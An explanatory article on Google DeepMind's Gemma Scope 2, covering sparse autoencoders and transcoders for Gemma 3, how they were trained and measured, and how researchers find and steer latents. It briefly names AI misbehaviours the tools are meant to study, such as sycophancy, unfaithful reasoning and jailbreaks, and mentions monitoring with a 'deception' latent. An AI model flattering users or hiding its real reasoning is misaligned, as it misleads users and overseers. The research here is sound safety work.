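# Gemma Scope 2: Google DeepMind's open interpretability tools for Gemma 3

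## What Gemma Scope 2 contains

Gemma Scope 2 is a free collection of tools for studying what happens inside Gemma 3, Google's family of language models that anyone can download. The Language Model Interpretability Team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released it on 19 December 2025. Interpretability researchers examine the numbers a model computes to work out how it gets from its input to its output. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), gives safety as the team's motive, since it is hard to find out why a model misbehaves without seeing its internal workings.

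Gemma Scope 2 contains thousands of small neural networks, all for Gemma 3. Each one translates one kind of signal inside the model into a form that a person may be able to read. InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (2026) misidentified the model as Gemini 3, which belongs to Google's commercial model family.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a token passes through the model, each step of the computation produces a list of numbers called an activation. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It has 62 layers, and its main activation is 5,376 numbers long, according to the architecture printout in *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025). The 1B model has 26 layers and a main activation of 1,152 numbers.

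That main activation is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in, so earlier layers can influence later ones only through it. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens, which lets the model connect "she" with a name three sentences back. The MLP then processes each token separately using a set of neurons, 21,504 per layer in the 27B model. Each neuron produces one number, and together these numbers determine what the MLP adds to the residual stream.

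Trying to understand a model one neuron at a time, by looking at the text that activates each neuron, often fails because the same neuron responds to unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes as a hypothesised cause. Under this hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers. It does this by giving each concept a direction in the space of possible activations and letting the directions overlap.

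For example, suppose a model's activations had only two numbers but had to represent cats, the French language and tax law. The model could use the direction (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for French, and (0.6, 0.8) for tax law. The first number would then be polysemantic, because it would rise for both cats and tax law. This overlap causes little trouble as long as few of the model's concepts come up at the same time.

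### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to undo this mixing by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In a toy example with the activation (3, 4), the SAE scores the activation against each direction by multiplying the numbers in pairs and adding the results, which gives 3 for cats, 4 for French and 5 for tax law. Any score under a threshold, say 4.5, becomes zero. Only tax law remains, and multiplying its score of 5 by its direction, (0.6, 0.8), gives back (3, 4) exactly. The activation (5, 0.2) scores 5 for cats, 0.2 for French and 3.16 for tax law. Only cats remains, so the reconstruction is (5, 0), which loses the 0.2, and real SAEs make this kind of error all the time.

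In symbols, with x for the activation, f for the list of strengths and x̂ for the reconstruction:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the learned directions, and the function σ sets low scores to zero. Training adjusts all the weights to make x̂ close to x while keeping most of f at zero. Training uses no list of concepts, so a researcher would have to work out labels like those in the toy case afterwards, from the text that activates each direction.

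For that reason, *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper on the release (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), calls each learned unit a latent rather than the more common "feature", which is also used for whatever concepts the model itself may represent. A latent may or may not correspond to one of those concepts. The number of latents in an SAE is its width, and the average number active on a token is its L0. The toy SAE has a width of 3 and an L0 of 1. A typical SAE for the 27B model has 262,144 latents for an activation of 5,376 numbers, or about 49 latents per number, and somewhere between 10 and 150 of them are active on a given token.

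### Transcoders, CLTs and crosscoders

An SAE describes the model's state at one point, but not how the model gets from there to the next point. A transcoder has the same form, but it reads the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. If an MLP turned (3, 4) into (−2, 1), an SAE at its input would have to reproduce (3, 4), while a transcoder would have to produce (−2, 1). *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the transcoder as a sparse proxy for the layer's internal logic.

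Transcoders help researchers trace circuits, the chains of steps by which a model reaches an answer. An MLP is nonlinear, so the effect of one input on one output depends on the other inputs. When researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders and hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between any two latents becomes linear, so they can calculate how much one latent contributed to another.

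Three further designs deal with shortcomings of the basic ones:

- **Skip transcoders** add a linear path from input to output, so the prediction gains a term W_skip x. Part of what an MLP does is close to linear anyway. With the extra path, the latents are free to describe the rest.
- **Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs)** cover all the layers of a model together. An ordinary transcoder knows only its own MLP, while a CLT latent, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, reads the input of one MLP and can contribute to the outputs of all the MLPs downstream. One latent can then stand for something that separate transcoders would have to find again at each layer.
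- **Crosscoders** apply the same idea to SAEs by training on activations from several layers at once. Those in Gemma Scope 2 are "weakly causal": a latent reads from a single layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and later ones, so it cannot use information from further on in the model to explain something earlier.

The word "dictionary" covers any one of these trained networks.

All of this assumes that neurons are a poor unit of analysis, but recent evidence has weakened that assumption for MLPs. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder latents whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3, these near-copies made up 5.9% of the dictionary for the 1B model and 37.1% for the 27B model. They are active far more often than other latents and accounted for 57.9%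 and 82.8% of all latent activity, respectively, which means that a good part of what a transcoder finds in those layers is neurons the model already had.

Superposition still matters. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are about as easy to interpret as latents only when they are most strongly active, and are harder to interpret across their wider range of activations. Early layers contain few near-copies. Transcoders are also much better at capturing narrow concepts. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching latent responded to its phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. The result also applies only to MLPs, and the residual stream has no neurons of its own to use instead.

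### The inventory

Gemma 3 comes in five sizes: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B. Each size has a pretrained version (PT) and a version that Google tuned to follow instructions and chat (IT), which makes ten models. McDougall and colleagues provide every dictionary in the table below for both versions.

| Dictionary | What it covers | Layers | Widths | Target L0 | Gemma 3 sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
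| SAE | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output (separate SAEs) | Every layer | 16k, 262k | 10, 100 | All |
| SAE, wider sweep | The same three sites | Four depths | 16k, 65k, 262k; also 1m for the residual stream | 10, 50, 150 | All |
| Transcoder, with and without skip | MLP input to MLP output | Every layer | 16k, 262k | 10, 100 | All |
| Transcoder, wider sweep, with and without skip | MLP input to MLP output | Four depths | 16k, 65k, 262k | 10, 50, 150 | All |
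| Crosscoder | Residual stream | Four depths together | 65k, 262k, 524k, 1m | 50, 150 | All |
| CLT, with and without skip | MLP inputs to MLP outputs | All layers together | 262k, 524k | 50, 150 | 270M and 1B |

The four depths lie about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. Counting from zero, as the file names do, they are these layers:

| Gemma 3 size | 25% | 50% | 65% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
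| 270M | 5 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 1B | 7 | 13 | 17 | 22 |
| 4B | 9 | 17 | 22 | 29 |
| 12B | 12 | 24 | 31 | 41 |
| 27B | 16 | 31 | 40 | 53 |

At these depths, McDougall and colleagues also include repeat training runs from different random starting points, for one combination of width and L0 per type. Researchers can use them to check whether a latent reappears across runs or appears in only one.

Some widths have two names. The width called "256k" in the technical paper is "262k" in released files, such as the one behind Neuronpedia's *25-GEMMASCOPE-2-TRANSCODER-262K*. Both mean 262,144 latents (256 × 1,024). Similarly, 64k and 65k both mean 65,536, and the paper's 512k is the 524k of the table. File names also replace the L0 with a label. According to Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card, "small" means 10 to 20 active latents per token, "medium" 30 to 60 and "large" 60 to 150.

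The three larger models probably lack CLTs because training them would take too many computing resources. McDougall and colleagues note that the parameter count of a multi-layer dictionary grows with the square of the number of layers, since latents at each layer need separate output weights for every later layer. Counting each layer with itself, the 1B model has 351 pairs of layers that need weights. The 27B model has 1,953, and its activation vectors are nearly five times as long.

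### Scale

Google DeepMind says it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total for Gemma Scope 2. It says the release is, to its knowledge, the largest open-source release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. Those figures make the claim about its size plausible.

For each latent, an SAE has two weights per number in the activation, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. A 262k-wide SAE on the 27B model's residual stream therefore has 2 × 262,144 × 5,376, or about 2.8 billion, parameters, more than twice as many as the Gemma 3 1B model. The 1m-wide version has about 11.3 billion, over 40% as many as the 27B model itself. Gemma Scope 2 includes two 262k-wide residual-stream SAEs for each of the 27B PT model's 62 layers, and these alone have about 350 billion parameters.

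Most of the storage holds activations, which the team saves to disk because recomputing them for every training run would cost more. At four bytes per number, one token's residual stream at one layer of the 27B model takes about 21.5 kilobytes, and training uses billions of tokens.

### The first Gemma Scope

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) was DeepMind's earlier release, for the previous generation of models, Gemma 2. It presented more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different L0s, with more than 30 million latents between them. The project filled about 20 pebibytes of disk, roughly a fifth of what its successor needed. Google DeepMind credits it with enabling research on hallucination, on identifying secrets that a model knows, and on training safer models. The SAEs covered every layer of the 2B and 9B models at the same three sites, but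 only three layers of the 27B. Among the chat-tuned models, only the 9B had SAEs, also at three layers. There was one set of transcoders, for the 2B. The practical gain in the 2025 release is therefore the coverage of large and chat-tuned models, along with transcoders at every layer and the multi-layer dictionaries, which are new.

### Intended uses

Google DeepMind hopes researchers will study mostly chatbot behaviours. These include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), the mechanisms behind refusals, hallucinations, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and unfaithful reasoning, where the reasoning a model writes out differs from the computation that produced its answer. The announcement also mentions auditing and debugging AI agents. Its example is a latent for online scams and fraudulent emails, which activates on words such as "defrauding"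 and "Nigerian Prince". Covering the 27B model matters because some behaviours appear only in larger models.

McDougall and colleagues add a longer list of open problems, including whether SAEs beat simple baselines on practical tasks, how much of a model's content SAEs miss, and how robust the claims about interpretable latents are. They also write that they are less excited about inventing new SAE designs, which fits DeepMind's decision earlier in 2025 to put less effort into SAE research.

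### Where to find it, and whether there is a successor

The dictionaries are licensed under CC-BY-4.0, so anyone can use and adapt them, including commercially, if they give credit. The weights are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where Google's *Gemma Scope 2* landing page links to a separate repository for each model, such as "gemma-scope-2-4b-it". Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, hosts the interactive demo. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) focuses on safety-relevant latents in the 27B IT model and links to a tutorial notebook on loading the dictionaries. It directs complete beginners to the gentler demo for the 2024 release.

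Google announced Gemma 3's successor in *Gemma 4* (2026) on 2 April 2026, but DeepMind does not appear to have released a Gemma Scope for it. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation lists only Gemma Scope 2, for Gemma 3, and the original, for Gemma 2. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a study of how models refuse dangerous biology requests, therefore had to train its own SAE for a Gemma 4 model from scratch. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* now provides a ready-made set, which Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* page lists under June 2026.

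## How the dictionaries were trained and measured

Every dictionary in Gemma Scope 2 has to reconstruct activations accurately while using few latents at a time. These two aims conflict, and most of the training choices either balance them or correct a side effect of the conflict.

McDougall and colleagues ran the Gemma 3 models on text from the same distribution as the models' pretraining data and recorded the activations. Typical activation sizes vary by orders of magnitude between layers, so the same squared error could be huge at one layer and trivial at another. The team divided the activations at each site by a fixed number that made their average squared length 1, which let them use the same learning rate and similar settings at every site. After training, they folded the scaling back into the dictionaries' weights so that users can feed in raw activations.

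### Deciding which latents are active

For σ, the function in the encoder that sets low scores to zero, Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, applied to SAEs. It compares each latent's score z with a threshold θ, which the latent learns in training:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

In the toy SAE from earlier, the activation (5, 0.2) scored 5 for cats, 0.2 for French and 3.16 for tax law. If the three latents' thresholds are 4.5, 4.2 and 4.8, only the cats latent is active, so f = (5, 0, 0).

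Early SAEs used a simpler function, ReLU, which removes only negative scores. Here it would keep all three latents and give a very inaccurate reconstruction, about (6.9, 2.7). Subtracting 3.16 from every score would turn off the two unwanted latents, but it would also cut the cats latent from 5 to 1.84. JumpReLU avoids this because its threshold controls whether a latent is active without changing its strength.

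Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested JumpReLU on Gemma 2 9B against two other designs. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the highest scores, and Gated SAEs use a separate gate to choose the active latents. At the same L0, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK and better than Gated. Five human raters found the latents of all three designs about equally interpretable. The researchers call JumpReLU a "mild improvement", which seems fair.

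### The price of an active latent

The basic training loss adds a charge for each active latent to the squared reconstruction error:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

Here ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents and λ is the penalty for each one. In the toy case, leaving the French latent off gives a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04. Turning it on at a strength of 0.2 would remove that error but add λ to the loss, so it lowers the loss only if λ is below 0.04.

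Many earlier SAEs used a penalty on the total strength of the latents instead. That penalty is easier to train with, but it pushes every strength too low. Penalizing the number of active latents avoids this but is harder to train with, because training follows the slope of the loss. A small change in a threshold usually leaves the count for any one token unchanged, so the slope is zero.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this by considering the average loss over many tokens, which does change smoothly with the threshold. Raising a threshold slightly switches the latent off for the few tokens that scored just above it. For each of those tokens, the penalty falls by λ and the reconstruction error usually rises. A straight-through estimator approximates the slope of the average loss using tokens whose scores fall in a narrow window around the threshold. The threshold settles where a borderline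 activation reduces the reconstruction error by λ. In the original method, the penalty trains only the thresholds, and all other weights are trained on the reconstruction error alone.

Outsiders have found this method hard to use. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, describes runs that needed around 2 billion tokens and looked broken for about the first billion because L0 barely fell.

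### Aiming for a chosen L0

With the basic loss, a researcher who wants an L0 of 50 has to try different values of λ until one gives the right result. That would be expensive for thousands of dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues instead used a penalty that depends on the distance from a target, L*:

penalty = λ(2/L*)(L0 − L*)²

The table compares this penalty with the basic linear one for a target of 50 active latents. The slope is how much the penalty increases when one more latent is active.

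| Actual L0 | Linear penalty | Slope | Quadratic penalty | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40λ | λ | 4λ | −0.8λ |
| 50 | 50λ | λ | 0 | 0 |
| 62.5 | 62.5λ | λ | 6.25λ | λ |
| 75 | 75λ | λ | 25λ | 2λ |
| 100 | 100λ | λ | 100λ | 4λ |

With the factor 2/L*, the quadratic penalty has the same gradient as the linear one when L0 is 1.25 times the target. McDougall and colleagues write that the gradients roughly match at twice the target, but there the penalties have the same value (100λ in the table) and the quadratic one is four times as steep. This doesn't affect anyone using the released weights, but someone who reuses the formula with a λ chosen for the linear penalty will get much more pressure than expected at high L0 and much less near the target.

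The weak pressure near the target can keep a dictionary from reaching it. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same penalty to train a CLT on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They aimed for an L0 of 360, but it stalled at 452. By the formula, the slope there is about 1.02λ, so pushing L0 down further would have required a larger λ. In that CLT, 41.2% of the latents were dead, meaning they had stopped activating, compared with about 3% in their TopK versions. Zhuo and colleagues were promoting a competing method and used a different model and setup, so the figure for dead latents may not carry over to Gemma Scope 2. The stall, however, follows from the shape of the penalty, and Google's label for its sparsest dictionaries, which have a target of 10, covers L0s from 10 to 20.

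Zhuo and colleagues also report that many latents die if L0 falls too fast. McDougall and colleagues raised λ gradually from zero over the first 50,000 training steps, or about 205 million activations at 4,096 per step.

### Latents that are active too often

An L0 penalty limits how often latents are active on average, but doesn't control how evenly that activity is spread across them. Two latents that are each active on 10% of tokens receive the same penalty as one active on 19% and another on 1%. JumpReLU SAEs develop a few latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and people often cannot tell what these latents represent. By comparison, the average latent in a dictionary with 262,144 latents and an L0 of 50 is active on about one token in 5,200.

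In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tried adding a penalty on the square of each latent's frequency. In the example above, the squares add up to 0.02 for the even pair and 0.036 for the uneven one, so the uneven pair now gets the larger penalty. In tests on the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the added penalty largely eliminated the very frequent latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. McDougall and colleagues kept the quadratic L0 penalty as the main one for Gemma Scope 2 and added a second penalty aimed at frequent latents, but they do not give its formula.

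It is unclear whether removing these latents is a good idea. Smith and colleagues worried that the penalty might split an uninterpretable latent into several less frequent but equally uninterpretable ones. They also thought that some frequent latents might be meaningful. A workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, supports the second concern, reporting that most of these latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions and are never active together. The individual latents change with a different random initialization, but the subspace they span stays much the same. That suggests they reflect something real in the model, which a dictionary with a strict frequency limit would have to represent in some other way.

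### Absorption and Matryoshka training

Penalizing each active latent has another side effect, called feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stops responding in cases that a more specific latent covers. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words and names, including "she", "girl", "Sue" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate latent responded to that name instead. Anyone using the general latent to detect female names would miss "Lily" without knowing it.

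A small calculation shows why absorption happens. Suppose the model represents "female name" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for Lily, so that the activation for Lily is (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each direction must activate both, which gives a penalty of 2λ. If the Lily latent instead points along (1, 1), that latent alone can reconstruct the activation, and the penalty is only λ. The linear penalty is therefore always lower with absorption in this example.

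Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, is meant to remove that incentive. It puts the latents in a fixed order and requires several prefixes of the list (the first m latents, for several values of m) to reconstruct the activation without the rest. Bussmann and colleagues add up the errors:

reconstruction loss = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², summed over the chosen values of m

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. In the Lily example, let the female-name latent come first and the Lily latent second, and use prefixes of one and two latents. With absorption, the first latent is off, so the first prefix has an error of 2 and the total loss is 2 + λ. Without absorption, the first latent accounts for the (1, 0) part, which leaves an error of 1 in the first prefix, and the total is 1 + 2λ. Keeping the general latent active is now better whenever λ is below 1.

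Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka training reduced absorption on Gemma 2 2B but made reconstruction slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites similar results from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, but notes that Matryoshka training does not fully solve these problems.

McDougall and colleagues used a version of Matryoshka training but do not give the formula or the prefix sizes. They also do not report how much absorption remains in Gemma Scope 2. They show that in SAEs for the 1B PT model, latents earlier in the list tend to be active more often, as one would expect if they represent more general concepts. The ordering is loose, so a latent's position is only a rough guide to how general it is.

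### Transcoders and the skip term

For transcoders, the loss measures the error in predicting the MLP's output. A skip transcoder also has a linear path, W_skip x, which adds little to the size of a wide dictionary. In the 27B model, W_skip has 5,376², or about 29 million, weights, which is 1% of the weights in a 262k-wide transcoder and 16% of those in a 16k-wide one. McDougall and colleagues found that the linear path lowered FVU at a given L0 for both transcoders and CLTs. In a CLT, each linear path connects an MLP's input only to that same MLP's output. The linear path makes the results harder to interpret because it is not sparse, so the part of the MLP it accounts for is not broken down into latents.

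### Dictionaries for the chat models

For each IT model, the team started from the finished dictionary for the corresponding PT model and trained it further on chats. They took user prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had the Gemma models write the responses.

This fixed a weakness of the first Gemma Scope. Its chat SAEs were trained on a chat model's activations, but the text was pretraining data formatted as user prompts, with no responses from the model. Smith and colleagues suspected that such SAEs would miss concepts specific to chat, so they compared training new SAEs on chats with fine-tuning existing ones. Both methods beat the original SAEs at detecting harmful requests. They performed about equally well, so the team recommended fine-tuning, which takes less compute. They also tried resetting some latents before fine-tuning, in case the existing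 ones left no room for new concepts, but this made no clear difference to detection.

Starting from the PT dictionary also makes the two versions easier to compare, because each IT latent begins as the PT latent with the same number. Fine-tuning can change what a latent responds to, so a researcher should check that its PT label still fits.

### Fine-tuning on the model's predictions

An SAE trained on squared error may spend latents on large parts of an activation that hardly affect what the model does next. For what they call a "select few" dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues therefore added a short stage of end-to-end fine-tuning. They put the reconstruction back into the model and measured how much its predictions changed, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The loss for this stage is:

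L = (MSE + αβ·KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE / (KL + 10⁻⁸)

MSE is the reconstruction error, and β sets the weight of the prediction term, KL. The factor α puts KL on the same scale as MSE. If MSE is 0.2 and KL is 0.05, α is 4, which scales KL to 0.2. The two terms then have equal weight when β is 1. Training treats α as a constant, so it cannot lower the loss by changing α. McDougall and colleagues do not list which dictionaries went through this stage.

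### Building multi-layer dictionaries

Crosscoders and CLTs take much more compute to train, so the team built them from single-layer dictionaries it had already trained. The team tried the simplest method, which was to join the first latents from each layer's dictionary, since Matryoshka training should have made those the most general. Many latents from different layers then represented nearly the same concept.

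The team solved this by going through the layers in order, starting with the earliest. Each time they selected a latent, they excluded the most similar latents in later layers' dictionaries. They measured similarity by the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction, which shows how strongly the earlier latent's output would activate the later one. The combined dictionary started with a high target L0, based on the sum of its parts' L0s, and the team lowered this to the final target over 50,000 steps.

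In one crosscoder, the decoder directions were still fairly similar to their starting values at the end of training. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer latents are a good approximation to what a multi-layer dictionary needs. It could also mean that training settled on a solution near its starting point. A comparison with a crosscoder trained from scratch would help distinguish between these two explanations.

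The technical paper's appendix is inconsistent about how the team trained these dictionaries. It describes the final release as containing only JumpReLU SAEs, but it also says that the team typically trained multi-layer dictionaries with BatchTopK and then converted them to JumpReLU. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so a dictionary trained with it needs fixed thresholds before it can run on a single prompt. The released dictionaries work as JumpReLU either way, but the conversion can reduce quality. When Zhuo and colleagues converted their own CLT, L0 dropped from 360 to 289 and FVU rose from 27.0% in training to 29.0% on new text.

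### DeepMind's measurements

McDougall and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to measure the quality of an SAE or its latents. They report several measures, each of which captures only part of what a user might want.

Two of them concern reconstruction. FVU is the reconstruction error as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation, x̄:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

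An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than predicting the average activation. Delta loss is the increase in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. If the loss rises from 2.50 to 2.62, delta loss is 0.12. The team calculated both measures on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, leaving out special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text. The text came from the same distribution as the training data, so the results may not hold for unusual prompts.

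FVU was roughly the same for all three SAE sites, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. This is probably because the residual stream carries the output of all earlier layers, while an error in one MLP's output affects only that MLP's contribution. SAEs with similar FVUs can therefore have quite different effects on the model. In the 1B model, higher L0s and wider SAEs gave better reconstructions without much effect on interpretability scores.

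FVU can also mislead when a single direction accounts for much of the variation in the activations, which happens when a few numbers in an activation become extremely large, often on the first token. An SAE can then score well by reconstructing that direction even if it reconstructs everything else poorly. In an extreme case from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. For Gemma Scope 2, Delisle and Tan found that FVU outside that direction was about 2.1 times the total FVU, so a reported FVU of 0.15 would correspond to about 0.32 for the rest of the activation. DeepMind's figures may be less affected because they leave out the start token. Delisle and Tan found that dropping the first position nearly removed the problem in Llama-3.1-8B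 but made almost no difference in Qwen-2.5-7B.

McDougall and colleagues measured how often latents are active across 50,000 sequences of the same length. With an "aggressive" version of the frequency penalty, no latents were active on more than 10% of tokens. The penalty therefore does limit how often latents are active, but this result doesn't show whether it removed bad latents or only spread their activity among others.

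The team measured interpretability with a language model instead of human raters. They gave the model sequences that did and did not activate a latent, and it wrote an explanation of the difference. They then gave it the explanation with a shuffled set of sequences, and it had to pick out the ones that activated the latent. In residual-stream SAEs at four layers of the 1B PT model, latents that activated often scored slightly lower than those that activated rarely.

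Smith and colleagues warn against simply averaging such scores over all latents. An SAE could have an excellent average score if most of its latents each responded to one two-word phrase, even if a small group of uninterpretable latents did nearly all the reconstruction. They recommend weighting each latent by how often it is active. Showing scores by frequency, as McDougall and colleagues do, also helps expose this problem. Scores also need a baseline, because even an SAE with random weights can score above zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found this in a related test, in which a language model predicted how strongly a latent would respond. The random SAE scored clearly above zero, though well below the trained SAEs.

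## Choosing a dictionary, finding a latent and tracing a circuit

The right dictionary depends on whether a researcher wants to know what a model represents or how it computes an answer.

### Choosing a dictionary

For finding or steering a behaviour, DeepMind recommends a residual-stream SAE at one of the four selected depths, with a width of 262k and an L0 of 30 to 60. The residual stream is useful here because it carries the output of all the earlier layers. One reason to use these depths is that only they have SAEs with a medium L0. An SAE with an L0 of 10 leaves out more of the activation, while one with an L0 of 100 has more active latents to read on each token. With 262k latents, an SAE can represent narrow concepts. The model card by McDougall and colleagues also recommends a width of 64k, which needs a quarter of the memory.

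*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) examined two models built by the AI company Anthropic. Latents in early layers often responded to particular words, latents in late layers often promoted particular words as the next output, and more abstract latents were common in between. The 50% and 65% depths are therefore a sensible place to start for a behaviour such as sycophancy.

For circuits, DeepMind recommends the set of transcoders with skip connections that covers every layer. A circuit can pass through any MLP, so a layer without a transcoder would leave a gap in the explanation. The team suggests users may prefer a width of 16k here, because the compute needed for tracing grows quickly. For the 27B model, a full set of 262k-wide skip transcoders has about 177 billion parameters, while a 16k-wide set has about 13 billion. Compute also depends on L0, the number of active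 latents per token and layer. In the 27B model, a 20-token prompt activates about 12,400 latents at an L0 of 10 and about 124,000 at an L0 of 100.

The recommended SAEs are in the folder "resid_post" of each model's repository, and the transcoders are in "transcoder_all". Transcoders with a skip connection, such as the one behind Neuronpedia's *24-GEMMASCOPE-2-TRANSCODER-262K*, have file names that end in "affine". SAELens, a free software library, can load the SAEs in a few lines of code. The model card's loading example for the 4B model uses layer 12, which is not one of that model's four depths, so the example needs layer 9, 17, 22 or 29 instead.

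### Finding a latent

The usual way to find a latent is to run the model on two sets of prompts that differ only in the behaviour of interest. For sycophancy, one set could contain questions in which the user states a wrong opinion, and the other the same questions without the opinion. If the sets also differ in topic or length, the search will also turn up latents for those differences.

The researcher then records how strongly each latent responds to each prompt and ranks the latents by how well they separate the two sets. A common measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within a set. A latent that averages 6 on one set and 2 on the other, with a spread of 2, has a d of 2. One that averages 30 and 20, with a spread of 20, has a d of only 0.5, even though its raw difference is larger. In a dictionary with 262,144 latents, some will separate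 two small sets of prompts by chance. If one irrelevant latent in a thousand passes the cutoff, about 260 will get through, so the top candidates need a second test on new prompts.

Next comes reading the text that activates each candidate most strongly, which Neuronpedia displays for many of the dictionaries. If the examples fit the behaviour, the researcher changes the latent's strength while the model runs and looks for a change in its answers. To set latent i from its current strength f_i to a new value v, one adds the difference along its decoder direction d_i:

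x′ = x + (v − f_i) d_i

In the earlier toy SAE example, the activation is (3.2, 4.1), and the tax-law latent has a strength of 5.2 and a direction of (0.6, 0.8). Setting the latent to zero subtracts (3.12, 4.16) from the activation and leaves (0.08, −0.06), the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Subtracting the latent's contribution, instead of replacing the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, keeps the SAE's errors from affecting the result.

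Choosing v takes some care. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranked Gemma Scope 2 latents by Cohen's d and steered Gemma 3 12B with the top three, scaling the change by the largest activation in a set of reasoning texts. A large enough push in any direction will disturb a model, so a change in behaviour means little without a comparison. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) includes such a control for a Gemma model, with 960 outputs produced by steering along five random directions. Comparisons can also be unfair if the pushes differ in size. Three latents in that paper had nearly perpendicular directions, so steering with all of them at once moved the activation about 1.7 times as far as steering with one at the same setting.

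### Why a label is only a hypothesis

Nobody can read the examples for hundreds of thousands of latents, so Neuronpedia provides short labels written by language models. A labelling model is given the text that activates a latent most strongly and describes what the examples have in common. The label may not fit weaker activations or kinds of text missing from the examples. It also describes when the latent is active, which may differ from its effect on the model's output.

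*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether latents with labels such as "political leaders" respond to the same content in another language, script or wording. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one to the other without changing the words. Karne used 300 professionally translated sentences, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Each version had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length for comparison, making 3,600 texts in total. Native speakers checked the paraphrases.

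The main test used Gemma 3 27B and 16k-wide SAEs with an L0 of 10 to 20. Karne selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content rather than grammar or language. The table shows how often those latents were inactive on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
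|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents failed to respond to Serbian about four times as often as to reworded English, and to Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as to Latin script. A latent labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a visually impaired skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic. In the 1B and 12B models, the languages ranked in the same order, and the gap between scripts also grew with depth.

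The comparison with English probably overstates the problem, because Karne chose latents that were active on English and Russian. That choice does not affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, which is the more convincing result. Karne also looked only at the last token of each sentence, so a latent that responded to the skier earlier in the sentence would count as a miss. A more general latent may have responded instead.

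The labels may not be the main problem. Labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave nearly the same results, and so did the analysis without the filter for content labels. The latents do carry meaning across languages: an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase shared 39% of their combined active latents on average, against 13% for unrelated sentences. But their coverage is uneven, and a label doesn't show which languages a latent works in. Someone who plans to monitor a model with a "deception" latent would need to test it in every language the users write in.

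### Tracing a circuit

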